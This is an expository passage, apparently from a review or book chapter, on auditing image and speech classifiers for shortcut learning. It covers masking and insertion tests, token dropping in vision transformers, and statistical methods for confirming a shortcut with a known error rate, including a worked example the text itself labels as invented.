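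The experimenters blacked out 16 × 16 pixel patches in ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the black box in the driving study, classified the results. In one example, the network correctly identified a flatworm in the original picture. With parts blacked out, it labelled the picture "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles, "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which parts were missing. The label was wrong whether they removed the most important regions, the least important ones or a random selection.

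The same thing happened across 10,000 photographs. With half of each image blacked out at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The ResNet's predictions changed quickly even when Jain's team removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, most of the new predictions had little to do with the original one.

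Jain and colleagues also examined removal as a test of reliance. They used LIME, a common explanation method that scores the importance of image regions by switching them off and on. They blacked out the regions that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet and counted how many of its answers changed. They did the same with rankings made for other networks and with random rankings. The ResNet's answers changed at about the same rate in every case, so the removal test did not distinguish important regions from random ones.

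It is less clear how far this applies to a single small patch. A 17 × 17 patch covers only 1.8% of a picture in the driving study, and Jain's most dramatic results come from much larger masks. But the driving study's black box had only two possible answers, so any disturbance from a mask had to push towards one of them. Plain squares of average colour, which the study used as comparison patches, also flipped some answers, so an auditor who covers a curb and sees "car" change to "no-car" can't be sure that the missing curb was the reason.

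### Removing a feature without leaving a hole

The simplest remedy is to choose a better filling for the missing region. Researchers have used black, random colours, noise and blurred versions of the region, but Jain and colleagues find no clear justification for treating any of them as neutral. When they repeated LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours, the regions it picked out agreed little more than random choices would have. An auditor can still try several fillings and distrust any result that changes with the filling. More natural fillings can introduce evidence of their own. In a check of the saliency maps, DeGrave replaced pixels with those of an average COVID-positive X-ray, which is closer to swapping image content than removing it.

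Another remedy is to train the network on images with missing parts, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Jain and colleagues removed a random half of the patches during training. Masking changed the retrained ResNet's predictions much less, and removing regions once again distinguished important ones from unimportant ones. But the retrained network may have learned different shortcuts from the one under audit, and an auditor who can only query the black box can't retrain it anyway. The same objection applies to the cropped X-rays, which show what a network learns without the markers but not how the original network used them.

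Vision transformers offer a cleaner solution. They cut the image into squares and turn each into a *token*, a list of numbers that also records the square's position. They can process any number of tokens, so the experimenter can drop some without replacing them. In Jain's experiments, a small vision transformer kept its original answer even after losing large parts of the image, and when its answer did change, the new one was usually related to the old. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends transformers for this kind of debugging on the same grounds, citing Jain's team and a 2023 paper by Balasubramanian and Feizi on the bias in convolutional networks.

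Dropping tokens requires changing how the network processes its input, which black-box access does not allow. An auditor who can submit only complete images has to fill the hole with pixels, even if the network is a transformer. The network's owner could offer token removal as an extra function without revealing the weights.

Generated images also avoid the hole. DeGrave and colleagues used a CycleGAN, a pair of image generators trained together. One learned to turn negative X-rays into images that a separate network could not distinguish from positive ones, and the other learned the reverse. Training also required an image translated there and back to match the original, which discourages needless changes. The generators altered the lungs, as real disease would, but they also frequently added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders.

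On the edited images, the COVID-19 classifiers' area under the curve fell from 0.991 to 0.14 in one dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 in the other, so they mostly ranked the images the wrong way round. This shows that the generators had changed most of what the classifiers used. It doesn't confirm any particular shortcut, because lungs, markers and borders changed together. The generators also learned the differences between two sets of images without using the classifiers, so some of those differences may not affect the classifiers' output. To confirm that the marker matters, an auditor would need an edit that changes the marker and leaves the lungs alone. For a small printed letter, a manual swap is simpler, but generated edits are more useful for features with no clear outline, such as the brightness of a border.

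Experimenters can sometimes change the scene instead of the picture. DeGrave describes a study of a skin-cancer classifier approved for the European market, in which investigators compared its outputs before and after drawing on patients' skin with gentian violet, a dye that surgeons use for marking. They found that the classifier relied partly on these marks. Such photographs contain no pasted edges or masks, and doctors really make such marks. The method suits features that someone can add by hand. A team testing a driving system could likewise photograph a street before and after moving a trash can.

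### Adding and removing bandages and X-ray markers

In *Efficient Unsupervised Shortcut Learning Detection and Mitigation in Transformers*, Kuhn, Sadiya and colleagues (2025) combine insertion with token removal. They mainly aim to repair networks, but their experiments also test whether a network relies on a shortcut. In one dataset of skin lesion photographs, coloured bandages appear in 1,000 of the 2,000 benign training images but only ten of the 2,000 malignant ones. A network can therefore learn to associate bandages with benign lesions, which could lead it to miss a cancer.

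Even those ten malignant images were artificial. The researchers had to make their own test images of this combination, so they cut bandages out of unused photographs and pasted them onto 100 images of malignant lesions, varying the size, colour and position to match the training data. The network, a vision transformer, recognised only 51.7% of these lesions as malignant.

This case is a problem for the view that only unedited images count as evidence. When a shortcut predicts the label almost perfectly, very few ordinary images show the shortcut and the true feature disagreeing. Without insertions, no one would notice the failure until a patient had both a malignant lesion and a bandage.

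To remove the shortcut, Kuhn and colleagues grouped the images by the network's internal representations and identified patches typical of the group with the shortcut. They then dropped the tokens in each new image that resembled those patches. They did this for bandages, letters added to knee X-rays, and the Chinese watermarks that often appear on pictures of cartons in ImageNet. The table gives the share of correct answers on images where the shortcut points to the wrong class.

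| Test images | Original network | Tokens dropped | Tokens dropped and last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant lesions with bandages | 51.7% | 61.0% | 74.7% |
| Arthritic knees with letters | 37.3% | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| Storage chests with watermarks | 69.0% | 75.0% | 87.0% |

The middle column matters most for an audit, because there the network still has its original weights. The improvement is large for knees and modest for bandages and watermarks, perhaps partly because the method did not always find the shortcut. It dropped at least one token in every knee image with a letter, but in only 89.6% of the images with bandages and 86.0% of those with watermarks. Dropping one token may also leave much of a bandage visible.

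Dropping tokens also lowered accuracy on the knee images where the letter had been helping. In training, half of the healthy knees had a letter but only 2.5% of the arthritic ones did, so the letter suggested "healthy". The test set had four groups of 100 images, healthy and arthritic knees with and without letters. Dropping tokens raised accuracy on arthritic knees with letters by 42.7 percentage points, but it raised the average over the four groups by only 4.2 points, so the four changes add up to 16.8 points. Accuracy on images without letters can't have changed, because the method dropped no tokens from them. Accuracy on healthy knees with letters must therefore have fallen by about 26 points.

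So the network had needed the letter to be right on roughly a quarter of those healthy knees. This is reliance in the sense of the second view, and an insertion test alone would not have measured it. The drop could in principle come from losing part of the picture rather than the letter specifically. Jain's finding that a transformer usually keeps its answer when random tokens are removed makes this less likely, but removing the same number of unrelated tokens from the same knee images would be a better check.

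Redundant shortcuts were a problem here too. When Kuhn and colleagues applied the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they expected the network to use gender as a shortcut. The typical patches instead showed neckties, jewellery and clothing colours, and after the researchers removed one shortcut, the network switched to another.

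## Third view: confirmation needs a test with a known error rate

When Kuhn and colleagues removed the image tokens that showed bandages, their network recognised about nine more of the 100 malignant lesions with bandages. With another 100 photographs, the gain might have been twenty or zero. Flip counts have the same weakness, because they describe only the images that the researchers happened to edit. People who hold the third view call a shortcut confirmed only if a harmless patch would rarely produce the same result. The auditor has to state in advance what a harmless patch would do, limit how often the test may give a false positive, and require an effect large enough to matter.

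Statistics may seem out of place here, since a trained network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image. If a pasted curb flips the answer at 20 of 198 positions in one photograph, that count is exact. The uncertainty comes from the choice of photographs. The auditor has edited a sample of street scenes and wants to make a claim about scenes outside the sample. (The claim covers only this trained network, and a second copy would need its own test.)

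### The null hypothesis

Let $c_{ij}$ equal 1 if pasting the candidate at position $j$ of image $i$ flips the black box's answer, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $r_{ij}$ be the same for the comparison patch. With $m$ positions per image, the difference in flip rates for image $i$ is

$$d_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(c_{ij}-r_{ij}\right).$$

If $\Delta$ stands for the average of $d_i$ over all images of the kind under study, the null hypothesis is

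$$H_0:\ \Delta \le 0.$$

The null hypothesis is that the candidate flips the black box's answer no more often than its comparison patch does in the same images and positions. Taking the difference within each image removes much of the influence of that image's distance from the threshold. At a 5% significance level, the auditor wrongly confirms, on average, at most 5% of the candidates for which the null hypothesis is true.

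A useful null hypothesis has to compare the patch with something else, not just state that the patch has no effect. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* that a neural network's output generally depends on every part of its input, so any edit changes the output at least slightly. The hypothesis of no effect is therefore false for every patch before anyone collects data.

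*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) similarly frames claims about how a model responds to altered inputs as hypothesis tests. The null and alternative hypotheses each correspond to a set of possible models, and the user has to decide which set the model belongs to. In a shortcut test, one set contains the networks that the candidate shortcut misleads no more than its comparison patch does.

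This definition also works for tests that don't use pasting. An auditor who holds the second view can set $c_{ij}$ to 1 when covering the candidate in an ordinary photograph changes the answer, and $r_{ij}$ to 1 when covering a comparison patch changes it. The third view therefore adds a standard of proof to either of the other two. Like a simple flip count, it doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

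### 19,008 insertions from 96 images

An auditor who pastes one candidate into each of 96 images at 198 positions, the numbers Rosenzweig and colleagues used, gets 19,008 outputs. Outputs from the same image resemble each other because they all depend on how close that image already was to the threshold.

Statisticians measure this resemblance by the intraclass correlation $\rho$, the correlation between two results from the same image. With $n$ images, $m$ positions per image and a variance of $\sigma^2$ for a single result, the variance of the overall average is

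$$\frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\left[1+(m-1)\rho\right].$$

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of results by it gives the number of independent results that would be equally informative. With an invented $\rho$ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 197 × 0.3 = 60.1, and the 19,008 results are as informative as about 316 independent ones.

For a flip rate of 10%, a 95% interval that treats all insertions as independent extends about 0.4 percentage points either way, while the corrected interval extends 3.3 points.

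Trying more positions hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed $n/\rho$, which is 320 here. Using only every second position would halve the number of queries but lower the effective number only from 316 to 313. Doubling the number of images would double the effective number. An auditor with a fixed number of queries should therefore use many images and fewer positions, unless the aim is to map where the patch works.

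Host images from the same driving sequence are not independent either, so the auditor can average the differences within each sequence and count each average as one observation.

### Tests for a single candidate

The simplest way to deal with the repeated positions is to reduce each image to its difference $d_i$ and analyse only those $n$ numbers. If $\bar d$ is their average and $s$ their standard deviation, the usual paired test computes

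$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

and compares it with a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. This works well with many images. With few images it relies on the differences being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful for flip counts, since a few images near the threshold can account for most of the flips.

A *sign-flip permutation test* avoids that assumption. If the candidate and the comparison patch are interchangeable, swapping their labels in any image is harmless, and the swap turns $d_i$ into $-d_i$. The auditor keeps the sizes of the differences, gives each a random sign, and recomputes the average. After $B$ such repetitions, with $b$ of them giving an average at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

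$$p=\frac{1+b}{1+B}.$$

DeGrave and colleagues used the same formula for their random marker swaps. Each swap required a new query, whereas the sign flips only rearrange results the auditor already has.

The added 1 stands for the real arrangement, which is one of the possible ones. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, including that the random draws do not repeat an arrangement. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) reports that much published work omits the 1, which understates the p-value by about $1/B$. With 999 repetitions, the error hardly matters for one patch, but it can invalidate a study of many patches.

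A p-value doesn't show how large the effect is, so the auditor also needs an interval. A *bootstrap* draws $n$ images at random from the original $n$, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average difference. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of these averages form an approximate 95% interval. Each draw has to take a whole image with all its positions, because drawing single insertions would treat them as independent and bring back the interval of 0.4 points.

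If the auditor uses one position per image, each image gives two yes-or-no results, and *McNemar's test* is enough. It ignores images in which both patches flip the answer or neither does. Let $u$ be the number of images in which only the candidate patch flips the answer, and $v$ the number in which only the comparison patch does. Under the null hypothesis, each of these $u+v$ images is equally likely to be of either kind, so the p-value is the probability of at least $u$ heads in $u+v$ fair coin tosses. When $u+v$ is large, a two-sided version compares $(u-v)^2/(u+v)$ with a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

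The same test applies to the lesions with bandages, where different combinations of corrected and spoiled answers could have produced the net gain of nine. If dropping the tokens corrected nine answers and spoiled none, p is 1/512, or about 0.002. If it corrected 25 and spoiled 16, p is about 0.11. The test requires the number of answers that changed in each direction, and the two accuracy figures give only the net change.

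### Using scores instead of flips

Flip counts can miss large changes in score, as in Alavi's model of several shortcuts. If the black box returns numerical scores, the auditor can replace $c_{ij}$ and $r_{ij}$ with the changes in score, preferably in log odds, and leave the rest of the analysis as it is.

With the same number of images, score changes usually give a more sensitive test than answer flips, and they depend less on how close each image was to the threshold. But a patch can reliably shift the score without ever changing an answer, so an auditor should test the score shift and report the flip rate too.

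Scores also suit *mixed-effects models*, which keep the individual results and estimate how much they cluster. For image $i$, position $j$ and patch $k$, an auditor could write

$$s_{ijk} = \mu + \beta x_k + a_i + g_i x_k + q_j + \varepsilon_{ijk},$$

where $x_k$ is 1 for the candidate and 0 for the comparison patch. The coefficient $\beta$ is the candidate's average extra effect, and the test is whether it exceeds zero. The random effect $a_i$ allows each image its own starting level, $g_i$ allows the candidate's effect to vary between images, $q_j$ is the effect of the position, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the remaining error. Leaving out $g_i$ is an easy mistake. The model then treats the effect as the same in every image, and its standard error is too small if the effect in fact varies.

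Sahidullah, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Binary Classifier Black Boxes*, applied this kind of analysis to detectors that distinguish genuine speech from machine-generated speech. They extended earlier work by Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), who had already used the known settings of their edits to predict a black box's scores. Their general model is

$$s_i=\mu+d\,y_i+\boldsymbol\beta^\top\boldsymbol u_i+b_i+\varepsilon_i.$$

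Here $y_i$ is 1 for genuine speech and 0 for fake speech, $d$ is the gap between the two classes, $\boldsymbol u_i$ describes the edit, and $b_i$ is a random effect for a group such as the speaker.

The researchers created shortcuts by editing only the genuine or only the fake recordings in the training data. When the edit was white noise, an older type of detector had a class gap of 0.120 and a noise effect of 0.533, in standardised units. If the noise is in the same class in the test recordings as in the training recordings, the model predicts a gap of 0.120 + 2 × 0.533 = 1.19. If the noise moves to the other class, the predicted gap is 0.120 − 2 × 0.533 = −0.95, so fake recordings score higher than genuine ones. The detector's equal error rate, the rate at the threshold where both kinds of mistake are equally common, rose from at most 0.01% to over 99.9% when the noise moved. Adjusting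 the loudness had an effect of only 0.002.

These coefficients are useful for ranking edits by their effect, but they don't meet the third view's standard because the published tables contain no standard errors, intervals or p-values. An outside auditor can also use only part of the method, since they can edit the test data but cannot retrain the black box on edited training data.

Sahidullah and colleagues left the random effects for speaker and type of attack (the method that produced the fake speech) out of their models for edited recordings. They included them for unedited recordings, where the clustering was strong. For the older detector, in the analysis that used estimated noise, the variance was 8.57 between attack types, 0.10 between speakers and 2.69 for the remaining error. The scores of two recordings from different speakers but the same attack type thus have a correlation of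 8.57 ÷ 11.36 = 0.75, far above the invented 0.3. The test data contain 13 attack types, so thousands of recordings estimate the average score of fake speech only about as precisely as 13 ÷ 0.75, or 17, independent ones would.

The same researchers analysed a speaker-verification network, which scores how likely two clips are to come from the same person, without editing any audio. Having the same speaker in both clips raised the score by 0.534, and taking both from the same original recording added another 0.171. This suggests that the network uses recording conditions on ordinary data, which is the kind of evidence the second view requires. The test list contained 581,480 pairs, but they came from only 1,251 speakers.

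### Testing many candidates

A proxy can easily produce 50 candidates. If all of them are harmless and the auditor tests each at the 5% level, two or three will pass on average. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the confirmed candidates. The auditor sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

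$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{M}\,q,$$

where $q$ is the acceptable false discovery rate. The $k$ candidates with the smallest p-values are then confirmed.

With 50 candidates and $q$ = 5%, the threshold for the smallest p-value is 0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001. A sign-flip test with $B$ repetitions can't give a p-value below $1/(1+B)$, so the auditor needs at least 999 repetitions to reach that threshold. With 199 repetitions the minimum is 0.005, and a single real shortcut among 49 harmless patches could never pass, however strong its effect. Five candidates that all reached 0.005 would pass together, because the threshold for the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.005.

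The number of images sets a similar limit. Nine images allow 2⁹ = 512 sign patterns, so the p-value can't fall below 0.002. Ten images allow 1,024, which is just enough, so each candidate needs at least ten host images. Rosenzweig and colleagues pasted each candidate only into the image it came from, so their design can test the candidates only as a group.

*Permutation p-values should never be zero* identifies zero p-values as the greatest concern in multiple-testing procedures. Suppose an auditor uses 19 random sign patterns and forgets to add 1 to the numerator and denominator when calculating the p-value. A harmless patch then has about a 5% chance of beating all 19 and getting a p-value of zero. On average, two or three of 50 harmless patches will do so. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure will confirm every patch with a p-value of zero, since zero is below any threshold.

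The procedure's guarantee holds for independent tests and for many positively dependent ones. Tests of candidates that share host images are not independent. For arbitrary dependence, Burns and colleagues point to the stricter Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/$M$. For 50 candidates this sum is about 4.5, so the minimum number of repetitions rises from 999 to 4,499.

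None of these corrections helps if the auditor uses the same results to pick the candidates and to confirm them. Burns and colleagues call the resulting bias the winner's curse. If 50 patches have no effect and the auditor measures each with a standard error of two percentage points, the best of them will appear to have an effect of about 4.5 points. To avoid this, the auditor should select candidates on one set of images and test them on another, taken from different driving sequences.

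Choosing by the proxy's scores is less of a problem, because it doesn't use the black box's results. But the illustrations in the 2021 study show patches that were among the most successful on the black box, so a reader who judges the method by those examples will get too favourable an impression.

### Comparing a patch with random replacements

An auditor can also compare a patch with many random replacements for the same part of the image. This approach builds on the *conditional randomization test*, which Candès and colleagues introduced in *Panning for Gold* (2016) to select relevant variables from a large number.

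The test checks whether a variable $B$ carries information about an outcome $A$ beyond what the other variables $C$ provide. If it doesn't, replacing $B$ with a fresh draw from its distribution given $C$ leaves the joint distribution of $A$, $B$ and $C$ unchanged. The tester makes many such replacements, computes a statistic after each one, and sees whether its value on the real data is unusual by comparison. For an image, $A$ could be the network's output, $B$ the content of one region and $C$ the rest of the picture. The tester would then have to know what could plausibly fill that region, given the rest.

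Burns and colleagues adapted this idea to black boxes. In their Interpretability Randomization Test, a generative model fills the region $K$ times, and the black box scores each version. The p-value is again one plus the number of versions that score at least as high as the original, divided by $K+1$. Testing 50 patches with 999 replacements each takes 49,950 queries per image.

Their One-Shot Feature Test needs only one replacement per patch. For patch $i$, let $z_i$ be the original score minus the score after replacement. If the patch is no more important than its replacement, $z_i$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so the number of large negative values indicates how many of the large positive ones arose by chance. The test looks for a cutoff $z^*$ such that

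$$\frac{1+\#\{i: z_i\le -z^*\}}{\#\{i: z_i\ge z^*\}}\le\alpha,$$

and selects every patch with $z_i \ge z^*$. If 40 patches lie above the cutoff and one lies below its negative, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1) ÷ 40 = 5%.

The researchers applied the One-Shot Feature Test to Inception v3, an image classifier, with 50 ImageNet photographs and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-chosen patches. The error rate for these 72 is unclear, because the published guarantee for several patches per image is $N\alpha$, where $N$ is the largest number of patches in any image. With 222 patches in 50 images, at least one image must have had five or more, so the bound is at least 5 × 0.2 = 100% and guarantees nothing. In simulations with known answers, the false discovery rate stayed below or very close to 20%, but results on real images may differ. An auditor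 who tests one patch per image keeps the guarantee at the target rate.

One of the photographs, of an airship, shows a more basic limit. When the generative model replaced the airship, the network's probability for the correct class fell from 0.970 to 0.052. Replacing a patch of empty sky lowered it to 0.811, and the test selected that patch too. The sky was not informative, but the generated filling looked unrealistic, so the test had detected a real difference between the patch and its replacement. A known error rate only protects against chance, and a badly chosen comparison can still lead to a false confirmation.

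### Effects too small to matter

With enough images, a test will reject the null hypothesis even if the candidate flips the answer only 0.1 percentage points more often than its comparison patch. The third view therefore requires the auditor to set a minimum effect $\delta$ before collecting data, and replaces the null hypothesis $\Delta\le 0$ with $\Delta\le\delta$. To run the sign-flip test, the auditor first subtracts $\delta$ from every $d_i$. This version also requires the differences to be distributed symmetrically around their mean.

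The choice of scale can change the results considerably. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, also study detectors of fake speech. They define a shortcut dependency as one where the training data link an incidental feature to the label, and the network's internal representation encodes that feature beyond what the genuine traces of speech synthesis explain. To look for the second condition, they edit recordings, for example by adding four seconds of silence, and measure the relative change in a detection cost that combines both kinds of error.

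When Rubio and colleagues added silence to the start of the fake recordings, one detector's cost rose from 0.004 to about 0.26, an increase of more than 60 times its original value. The cost of another detector, trained on recordings with some of the silences trimmed, rose from 0.203 to about 0.30. The first detector's increase was 130 times as large as the second's in relative terms, but only about two and a half times as large in absolute terms. For this reason, they report the original costs.

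The researchers conclude that the detectors trained with trimming no longer depend on silence at all, because their costs changed little or even fell. But the second detector's cost rose by about half, which is hard to call small. A third detector, trained with trimming on a larger dataset, roughly doubled its cost, from 0.261 to 0.52, when they added silence to the start of all recordings, genuine and fake. The study gives no test or interval for the claimed independence.

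A non-significant result would not have shown that the effect is negligible either, since a test on three images will rarely reject any null hypothesis. To show that, the auditor has to reverse the null hypothesis to $\Delta\ge\delta$ and reject it. A full *equivalence test* also requires rejecting $\Delta\le-\delta$, which places the effect between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. For a patch suspected of causing false alarms, only the upper bound matters.

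The auditor confirms the candidate after rejecting $\Delta\le\delta$, dismisses it after rejecting $\Delta\ge\delta$, and leaves it undecided if the data rule out neither. For a single candidate at the 5% level, the auditor can read the decision from a 90% interval for $\Delta$, which leaves 5% on each side. The whole interval must lie above $\delta$ to confirm the candidate and below $\delta$ to dismiss it.

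### A worked example

The data in this example are invented. Three candidates came from a proxy: a curb, a trash can and a window. The auditor pastes each one into 12 host images from 12 drives that were not used to select the candidates, at 100 street-level positions, and does the same with a comparison patch. The minimum effect is two percentage points, and the acceptable false discovery rate is 5%. These are the results for the curb.

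| Image | Flips with curb | Flips with comparison patch | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 9 | +9 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| 3 | 31 | 17 | +14 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | +6 |
| 6 | 22 | 11 | +11 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | +8 |
| 9 | 27 | 15 | +12 |
| 10 | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| 11 | 14 | 7 | +7 |
| 12 | 10 | 5 | +5 |

The average difference is 74 ÷ 12 = 6.2 points. Twelve images allow 2¹² = 4,096 sign patterns, few enough for a computer to check them all instead of a random sample. Seven patterns, including the real one, give an average at least as high. The p-value under the null hypothesis of no difference is therefore 7 ÷ 4,096 = 0.0017.

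The auditor then subtracts the minimum effect of two points from each difference and repeats the calculation. This time, 46 patterns match or exceed the real one, and p is 0.011. With three candidates, the first Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05 ÷ 3 = 0.017, so the curb passes.

The auditor treats the other candidates in the same way.

| Candidate | Average difference | 90% interval | p for Δ ≤ 2 | p for Δ ≥ 2 | Decision |
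|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curb | 6.2 | 3.5 to 8.8 | 0.011 | 0.99 | Confirmed |
| Trash can | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.008 | Rejected |
| Window | 4.0 | −0.3 to 8.3 | 0.21 | 0.79 | Undecided |

The p-values for a negligible effect also need a correction for three tests, and the trash can's 0.008 is below the corrected threshold of 0.017. The window's average effect is twice the minimum effect, but it varies too much between images for a decision. If the window's true effect is four points, the auditor would need about 107 images for an 80% chance of confirming it at the 5% level, and somewhat more after the correction.

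### Adding images until the result is clear

Adding window images a few at a time and stopping as soon as the p-value is low enough would raise the test's error rate above its stated level, because each look at the data is another chance of a false positive. With ten equally spaced looks, an ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 19% of the time.

*Testing by betting* lets the auditor check the results after every image. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains that someone who claims a probability distribution describes a phenomenon should be willing to sell any bet on that phenomenon at the bet's expected value under the distribution. A sceptic who makes a lot of money from such bets has good evidence against the claim. *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting* (2021) uses this principle to test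 whether two samples come from the same distribution, and *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) applies it to image classifiers.

The bettor starts with a wealth of $K_0=1$ and bets against the null hypothesis in each round:

$$K_t=K_{t-1}\left(1+v_t\kappa_t\right).$$

Here $v_t$ is the fraction of the wealth at stake, chosen before the result is known, and $\kappa_t$ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the expected payoff under the null hypothesis is zero, the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. At the 5% level, the auditor can therefore stop and reject the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

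In a simple version for patches, each image is one round. The payoff is +1 if the candidate flips more answers than its comparison patch and −1 if it flips fewer. The bettor always stakes half the current wealth, so each win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and each loss halves it. The curb flipped more answers than its comparison patch in ten images and fewer in two, which gives a wealth of 1.5¹⁰ × 0.5² = 14.4. This is too low to reject the null hypothesis, but a win in a thirteenth image would raise the wealth to 21.6 and end the test. An ordinary test of the same wins and losses, with the number of images fixed at twelve, would have rejected the null hypothesis at p = 0.019. When the auditor can fix the number of images in advance, a test that allows stopping at any time therefore needs more images than an ordinary one.

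Wealth can also replace p-values when there are many candidates. To confirm $k$ of 50 candidates at a false discovery rate of 5%, each of the $k$ must reach a wealth of 50 ÷ (0.05 × $k$), which is 1,000 for one candidate and 500 each for two. This guarantee holds however the tests depend on each other, unlike the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee.

Teneggi and Sulam also rank features by how quickly they reach the threshold, reasoning that a stronger effect takes fewer rounds to detect. This worked in their experiments, but they have no proof for their tests' stopping times. Their features are concepts such as "stripes", measured in the classifier's internal representation of the image. An auditor who can only query the black box cannot access that representation, but can still use the betting scheme with pasted patches instead.

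## Whether a proxy and a black box learn the same shortcuts

Every test described so far starts from candidates found in a proxy. These candidates are a good guide to the black box if two networks trained for the same task usually learn the same shortcuts. If the networks often learn different ones, the auditor wastes queries on patches that don't affect the black box and misses some of the shortcuts it uses. Someone who expects the networks to share most shortcuts will also accept a candidate on less evidence from the black box itself, which is one reason the three views differ.

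In a made-up example, the training data contain 100 irrelevant features that predict the label. The black box uses 20 of them. The proxy picks up 60% of those 20 and 15% of the other 80.

| | Proxy flags it | Proxy misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box uses it | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Black box ignores it | 12 | 68 | 80 |

Of the 24 candidates, 12 are real shortcuts of the black box, so finding a shortcut in the proxy raises the auditor's estimate of the chance that the black box uses it from 20% to 50%. Insertion tests can rule out the 12 false candidates with some queries, but they can't reveal the 8 shortcuts that the proxy missed. Filling in this table for a real network would require a complete list of its shortcuts, so most of the evidence is indirect.

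### Masking the patches that a BagNet scores highest

Brendel and Bethge tested whether the parts of an image that matter to a BagNet also matter to ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They masked the 100 squares of 8 × 8 pixels that a BagNet scored highest, about 13% of a 224 × 224 image, and recorded the probability that each classifier still gave to its leading class. A lower probability means that the masked squares mattered more to the classifier. For comparison, they also masked squares chosen by four attribution methods, which use the tested classifier's own internals to estimate how much each pixel matters. DeepLIFT was the best of the four.

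| Network under test | DeepLIFT | BagNet-9 | BagNet-17 | BagNet-33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.162 | 0.158 | 0.151 | 0.193 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.379 | 0.281 | 0.263 | 0.291 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.479 | 0.394 | 0.371 | 0.393 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.423 | 0.339 | 0.326 | 0.359 |

BagNet-17 did better than DeepLIFT on all four networks, although it had no information about any of them. An auditor with a readable proxy could therefore find the image regions that are important to a black box better than someone who had full access to it and used one of these four methods.

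This is strong evidence that the networks use the same regions, but much weaker evidence that they use the same shortcuts. The BagNets drew most of their evidence from the objects themselves and largely ignored backgrounds such as the forest behind a deer, so the masks must have covered mainly genuine features. Two networks can both rely on a deer's eyes and legs and still differ in whether they use the forest.

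A few of Brendel and Bethge's examples involve misleading features. BagNet-33 and VGG-16 both misclassified a picture of a cleaver. BagNet-33 labeled it a Granny Smith apple because pieces of green cucumber in the picture had apple-like edges. Similarly, lettering in a picture of a miniskirt led to the label "book jacket". However, the highlighted patches come from BagNet-33's scores, so they explain its mistakes but only suggest an explanation for VGG-16's.

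Masking affected the deeper networks less. When BagNet-17's map guided the masking, the leading class kept a probability of 0.151 in VGG-16 and 0.371 in ResNet-152. Brendel and Bethge suggest that deeper networks take larger spatial relationships into account, so small masks remove less of what they use. In a separate experiment that supports this, they masked squares spread over a quarter of the image, first one at a time and then all together, and compared the sum of the single effects with the joint effect. The two are equal in a BagNet, and they matched closely in VGG-16 when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart. They matched less well in the deeper networks, which means that distant parts of the image influenced each other's effects.

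The correlation between the networks' logits gives a rougher comparison. VGG-16's logits had a correlation of 0.70 with BagNet-9's, 0.79 with BagNet-17's and 0.88 with BagNet-33's. Two accurate classifiers will have correlated scores even if they use different features, and Brendel and Bethge treat these figures as only a first hint. BagNet-33 correlated most strongly with VGG-16 but was the worst of the three at finding the squares that VGG-16 needed, perhaps because a score for a larger patch locates the evidence less precisely. An auditor who chose a proxy by logit correlation alone might therefore choose the wrong one.

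### Spurious features from one model in 89 others

Later studies looked for irrelevant features in one network and then tested many other networks for them. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) used a ResNet-50 trained adversarially, which helps a network resist small malicious changes to the pixels and also makes its internal features easier to interpret. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, people inspected the five features that contributed most to the class score. They labelled 630 of the 5,000 class-feature pairs as spurious, such as rippling water for "otter".

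Wang's team then ranked the validation images in each affected class by how strongly these features were present. The *spurious gap* is a model's accuracy on the ten highest-ranked images minus its accuracy on the ten lowest. The test involves no pasting or masking, so it measures behaviour on ordinary images, as the second view requires.

All 89 models that Wang and colleagues tested, including vision transformers, were 10% to 30% less accurate when the cues were absent. The models tended to have large accuracy gaps in the same classes. Across classes, the correlation between two models' gaps averaged 0.69, so one model's gaps account for a little under half of the variance in another's. The gaps varied 3.1 times as much between classes as between models. They conclude that a model's shortcuts depend far more on its training data than on how it is trained.

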